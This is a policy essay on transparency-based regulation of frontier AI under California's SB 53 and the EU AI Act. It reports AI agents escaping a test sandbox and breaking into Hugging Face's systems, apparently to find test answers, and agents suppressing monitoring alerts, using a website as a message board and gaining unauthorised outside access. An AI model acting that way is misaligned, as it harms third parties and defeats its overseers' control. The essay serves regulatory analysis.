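Defenders of the state laws can accept this arithmetic because they don't expect the fines to stop a dangerous release. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that it intended "to create more transparency" and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that AI changes so fast that detailed rules may soon be wrong, but that waiting for certainty leaves people exposed. In their view, the law therefore makes companies disclose evidence that lawmakers can use to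 write better rules later. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

One of the Carnegie report's writers has moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, both of which these laws regulate. Another writer has joined the California office that receives the incident reports. The report's argument doesn't depend on where they work, but readers should know about these ties.

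The argument is convincing about rules that nobody yet knows how to write, but less so about the fines, because a law meant to gather information still needs a penalty large enough to make companies report bad news. Admitting that a model deceived its developers could lead to lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws, which could cost a company far more than $1 million. Keeping incident reports from the public makes filing one less risky, so a small fine for staying silent is more likely to work, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the reports are complete.

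The DSA cases suggest that disclosure duties work best where someone other than the company can test what it reports. California's law relies mainly on whistleblowers and the public for this. Illinois will add auditors in 2028, and EU officials can already evaluate the models themselves. The Carnegie report accepts that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure it hears about enough serious incidents.

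California's emergency office will start producing yearly summaries of incidents in 2027. If the first summary lists few incidents or none, the legislature will have trouble telling whether the models behaved well, companies didn't report problems, or the problems that occurred didn't meet the legal definition of an incident.

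## How frontier AI developers have behaved so far

Frontier AI developers made safety promises before any law required them to. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, accepted a list of voluntary commitments at the White House, which the government couldn't punish them for breaking. Others joined over the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release, report what the models could do, and protect the weights of unreleased models from theft.

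### Promises without penalties

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed rubric for the eight commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and used it to score 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

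The researchers could score only public evidence, so a zero means that outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had kept its promise. The company may still have protected its weights without publishing the details, which it has good reasons to keep private. Three years later, when the European Commission first used its AI Act powers in August 2026, it asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("The EU asks AI developers to detail their safety practices").

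Several developers later wrote safety frameworks that went further than the White House commitments. Some promised to pause development if a model came close to having certain dangerous abilities. Keeping that promise would be costly, since rivals could carry on. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and rates nine AI companies twice a year, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their promises to pause. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported the finding.

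SB 53 gives developers no reason to restore such promises. Developers could once make a pause promise without consequence, but the attorney general could now enforce it, so a cautious lawyer would advise removing it. It isn't known whether such advice explains any of the four companies' changes.

Yet in August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller work continued, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. No regulator had ordered this. The pause came a few weeks after a serious incident involving OpenAI's models, which is a better explanation for it than anything in the company's framework. OpenAI did not withdraw any product or stop its research, but a two-week pause is a real setback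 for a company whose rivals were still training.

### The first complaint under SB 53

The first public accusation under California's law came about six weeks after it took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the company's safety framework. At that level, the framework required extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

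OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk was combined with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. The company judged that the model lacked such autonomy but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it. It relied on substitute tests and its own staff's judgement.

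The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute. SB 53 would have let it publish a clearer framework first and then release the model with the same safeguards. So even if the Midas Project won, developers would mainly learn to draft their frameworks more carefully. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, made a similar point, calling the alleged violation embarrassing because the law only requires a company to choose its own plan, follow it and be honest about it.

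The complaint also exposed a problem that better drafting won't solve, which is that OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, designed the test for whether it applied and ran the test. A court could overrule OpenAI's interpretation but would struggle to judge whether the test was sound, because SB 53 gives California officials no power to examine the model.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Ten months later, no penalty or ruling on the complaint is publicly known. Attorney General Rob Bonta said in December that his office was monitoring compliance with SB 53, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). He may have a good reason for waiting, but other developers will have noticed that a detailed public complaint has led to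 no visible action.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Without being told to, the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face found that the models had accessed five customer datasets. California later alleged that about 700 AI agents, meaning models that use tools and act with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

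Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own.

California's emergency office did not think OpenAI had to report the incident. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. A spokesperson added that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

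Legal scholars were less sure. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) agree that three of the law's four kinds of incident didn't apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far too small. The fourth kind is deception of the developer, and the public facts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking. They think the hardest condition to meet was that the incident had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

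They also object to how the definition works. Without a proper investigation, nobody can often say whether a model deceived its developer or whether the risk of catastrophe has risen. Under the law, a developer therefore has to know the answers before it must send the report that would help officials find them. Even a mandatory report needs little more than the date and a short summary.

If Snow was right, OpenAI's announcement went beyond what California's SB 53 required. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was investigating, so OpenAI's role might well have come out anyway. Other incidents are a better test of how much the company discloses voluntarily.

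| OpenAI incident | Who made it public | Formal report to the EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI five days later | Yes |
| Agents used a German-language website as a message board, May 2026 | Reuters | No |
| Agents targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software, May 2026 | Independent security researchers | None by mid-September |

The third column comes from Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident"), published in September. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for a security flaw to exploit.

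According to California's complaint, OpenAI later acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and OpenAI has not yet had the chance to contest the count in court. But the gap suggests that even a company that publishes a good deal will tell investigators more than it tells the public.

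OpenAI also allowed in outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their report on the agents' actions, published in late August, was unusually detailed for a company's internal failure, but OpenAI set its limits. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Calvin said the report therefore left open what OpenAI had known and when. The public still had no independent account of what the company's managers did.

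### California's response

Eleven days after the hearing, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in but might not cover the German website, since agents can take over a public site as a message board without touching anything confidential.

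OpenAI had fought the state's earlier and tougher bill, SB 1047, and did not support SB 53 until the governor had signed it. The Next Web cites a journalist's cynical explanation that the change let OpenAI advertise that its unreleased models were frighteningly good at hacking and take credit for slowing them down. OpenAI may also have had a more ordinary motive. It had already taken on the burden of disclosure, so a rule that made its rivals disclose too would add little to that burden.

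Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, though he was running for Congress when he made that argument. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, arguing that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Nobody can know whether an auditor would have spotted the weaknesses before July, but auditors with a legal mandate would not have needed OpenAI's permission to ask what its managers knew.

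Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. Fifteen states also demanded information about the incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta sued on 16 November under California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with rights a community shares. Both laws are much older than SB 53, and neither mentions AI.

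The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he complains of. Deterrence theory supports taking away the profits, because it removes the gain that Becker's offender weighs against the fine. The civil penalties are small by comparison, at 2,500 dollars per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be 400,000 dollars. Other ways of counting violations could produce a much larger total.

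OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents go against instructions.

Bonta's complaint could discourage other developers from publishing, because it uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including its October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A developer that had published nothing would have given Bonta less to quote. The effect on other developers depends on what a court punishes. They will learn to disclose more if OpenAI loses because it told investigators about 80 incidents and the public about 27, but they will learn to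 write less down if it loses because its disclosures were embarrassing.

OpenAI was already bound by security commitments when the incident happened. Bonta had required them in 2025 as a condition of letting the company restructure, and they included an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. A company can set up the required committee and hold its meetings but still miss what its systems are doing, as with Facebook's privacy programme.

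In December Bonta and another state senator, Josh Becker, announced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a bill that goes well beyond disclosure. It would limit the share of computing power that the leading labs may spend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Labs would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others, and the state's emergency office would review both limits every quarter. Monthly reports would show how much computing power went to safety work, and independent evaluators would check them. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs that are moving fastest.

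The bill may change a lot before anyone votes on it. If it passes, California will have moved from asking developers to describe their precautions to limiting what they may do, about a year after SB 53 took effect. That would roughly follow the second pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, in which a government tightens the rules for a whole industry when light regulation fails.

### The first questions from Brussels

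During the AI Act's year without penalties, most large developers signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

The summary of training data, which the act requires every provider to publish, was a better test of what firms do during a grace period than signing, which was a formal change. Euractiv reported that many developers had supplied only sketchy information or none at all. The duty appears to require little work, since it calls for a form and not a new product, so this result suggests that firms don't always readily do the paperwork. They probably held back because a candid summary could help copyright owners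 sue.

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represented providers during the grace year, describes the office's supervision until then as very cooperative. The office asked the most advanced developers about their security, the access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models in use. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request and can then be fined for not answering.

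The Commission asked some developers no safety questions in August because it was already in close contact with them. It could therefore aim its first formal step at the firms it knew least about or trusted least.

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face incident, which California's office had thought too minor to report. The AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but is not very clear about how serious they must be. Euractiv inferred from the two unreported cases that OpenAI was reading the duty narrowly. The vagueness may still have helped the regulator in the Hugging Face case, because a company that can't be sure it is exempt has a reason to report. A company can use California's precise thresholds to work out that it doesn't have to report.

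In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed further information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face break-in and an incident in which a recent Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews. Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers a model that escapes during testing. The question is harder in the Hugging Face case because one of the models had not been released.

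The Commission went back to both companies in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute. The newsletter also covers an open letter from three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories want the Commission to be ready to escalate from evaluating models to imposing fines and removing models from the market, and to build the capacity to check developers' claims about themselves.

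No fine, formal finding of breach or order against a model has yet been announced. Three months is a short time, given that the Commission took 19 months to fine Temu over a document. The questions have become more specific with each round, but every known answer came from the developers themselves, and the AI Office has not announced any use of its power to evaluate a model.

### How far the older lessons carry over

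Most of the evidence about soft regulation concerns cookie banners, app stores and social networks. Frontier developers differ from the firms that run those, and some of the differences could make them more responsive to soft regulation and others less.

There are very few frontier AI developers, which should make a soft regime work better. The ICO had to check 1,000 websites, most of whose owners it had never dealt with. The AI Office, which had 38 people working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance in July 2026, can concentrate on a handful of companies. Officials can talk to each company every month, which provides the repeated contact that Scholz's tit for tat needs. Every developer will also hear about a penalty on any other. But each company is so important that shutting out even one would be a political event, and regulators get much of their expertise from the companies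 they supervise.

Soft regimes work less well on frontier AI developers because what happens inside their laboratories is hidden. The ICO's letters worked partly because anyone could load a website and check for a "reject" button. All three OpenAI incidents in the table came to light after the agents had reached somebody else's systems. When a model misbehaves without leaving the laboratory, outsiders depend on the developer or one of its employees to tell them. If the public learns of a third of the incidents, as California's figures imply, a firm that cares only about penalties will discount the penalties by two-thirds before it considers delay or appeals.

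Employees may make up for some of this. More than 1,000 people at leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for a slowdown, so many seem worried enough to speak up. But SB 53's special protections may not cover an engineer who happens to notice something odd.

Competition between developers also makes guidance less effective. A website that added a "reject" button lost some advertising income but didn't fall behind its rivals. A developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and even a month's delay can cost it far more than the American fines. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web thought that only the leaders were in a position to ease off, and asked whether anyone expected xAI to slow down voluntarily. The four companies that weakened their promises to pause may have reasoned similarly.

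Competition between developers should make binding rules easier for them to accept, because a firm that wants to be more careful but fears its competitors can benefit from a limit that applies to everyone. In September the heads of several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to step up their safety efforts after Anthropic's chief executive called for coordination. Each lab still has a reason to break such an agreement, and none can easily check whether the others are keeping it. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wants a national law with mandatory standards and a mechanism for pausing. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, noted that some of the companies now asking for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

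Soft regulation works a little better on AI developers because they depend on governments and business customers. OpenAI needed Bonta's consent to restructure, and he obtained security commitments without fining anyone. Business customers can also switch to a rival, as publishers could leave an advertising network with a bad reputation. But they may not care about a break-in that didn't affect them. OpenAI stressed that the July incident had not affected its customers' data or its products.

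Governments depend on the developers too. The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI on their own. When the European Commission said it would fine Google 890 million euros under the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. A developer can expect some protection from a government that wants it to stay ahead of foreign rivals, which makes a regulator's threat to escalate less believable.

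The older cases differ most from frontier AI in the harm at stake. If a website tracks people for another year while a regulator sends warning letters, the regulator can still stop it and a court can still award compensation. A fine can't undo a catastrophe that kills thousands of people, and a firm can't pay more than it owns. Suppose that skipping a safety test earns a developer 500 million dollars and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that costs a trillion. The expected harm is 1 billion dollars, twice the gain. But if the whole company is worth 400 billion, its owners can lose at most that much, so their expected loss is 400 million. Owners who cared only about money would skip the test, even if the law made the company liable for all the harm. With California's maximum fine of 1 million dollars and no other liability, their expected loss would be 1,000 dollars.

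Guidance-first regulation works worse where the harm is irreversible, because it lets firms make mistakes and corrects them afterwards. Its defenders can reply that officials still don't know which precautions work, and can learn from incidents like the one at Hugging Face while the damage is small. That is a reasonable argument as long as officials hear about the small incidents. But California's emergency office reads the state's law as not having required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident.
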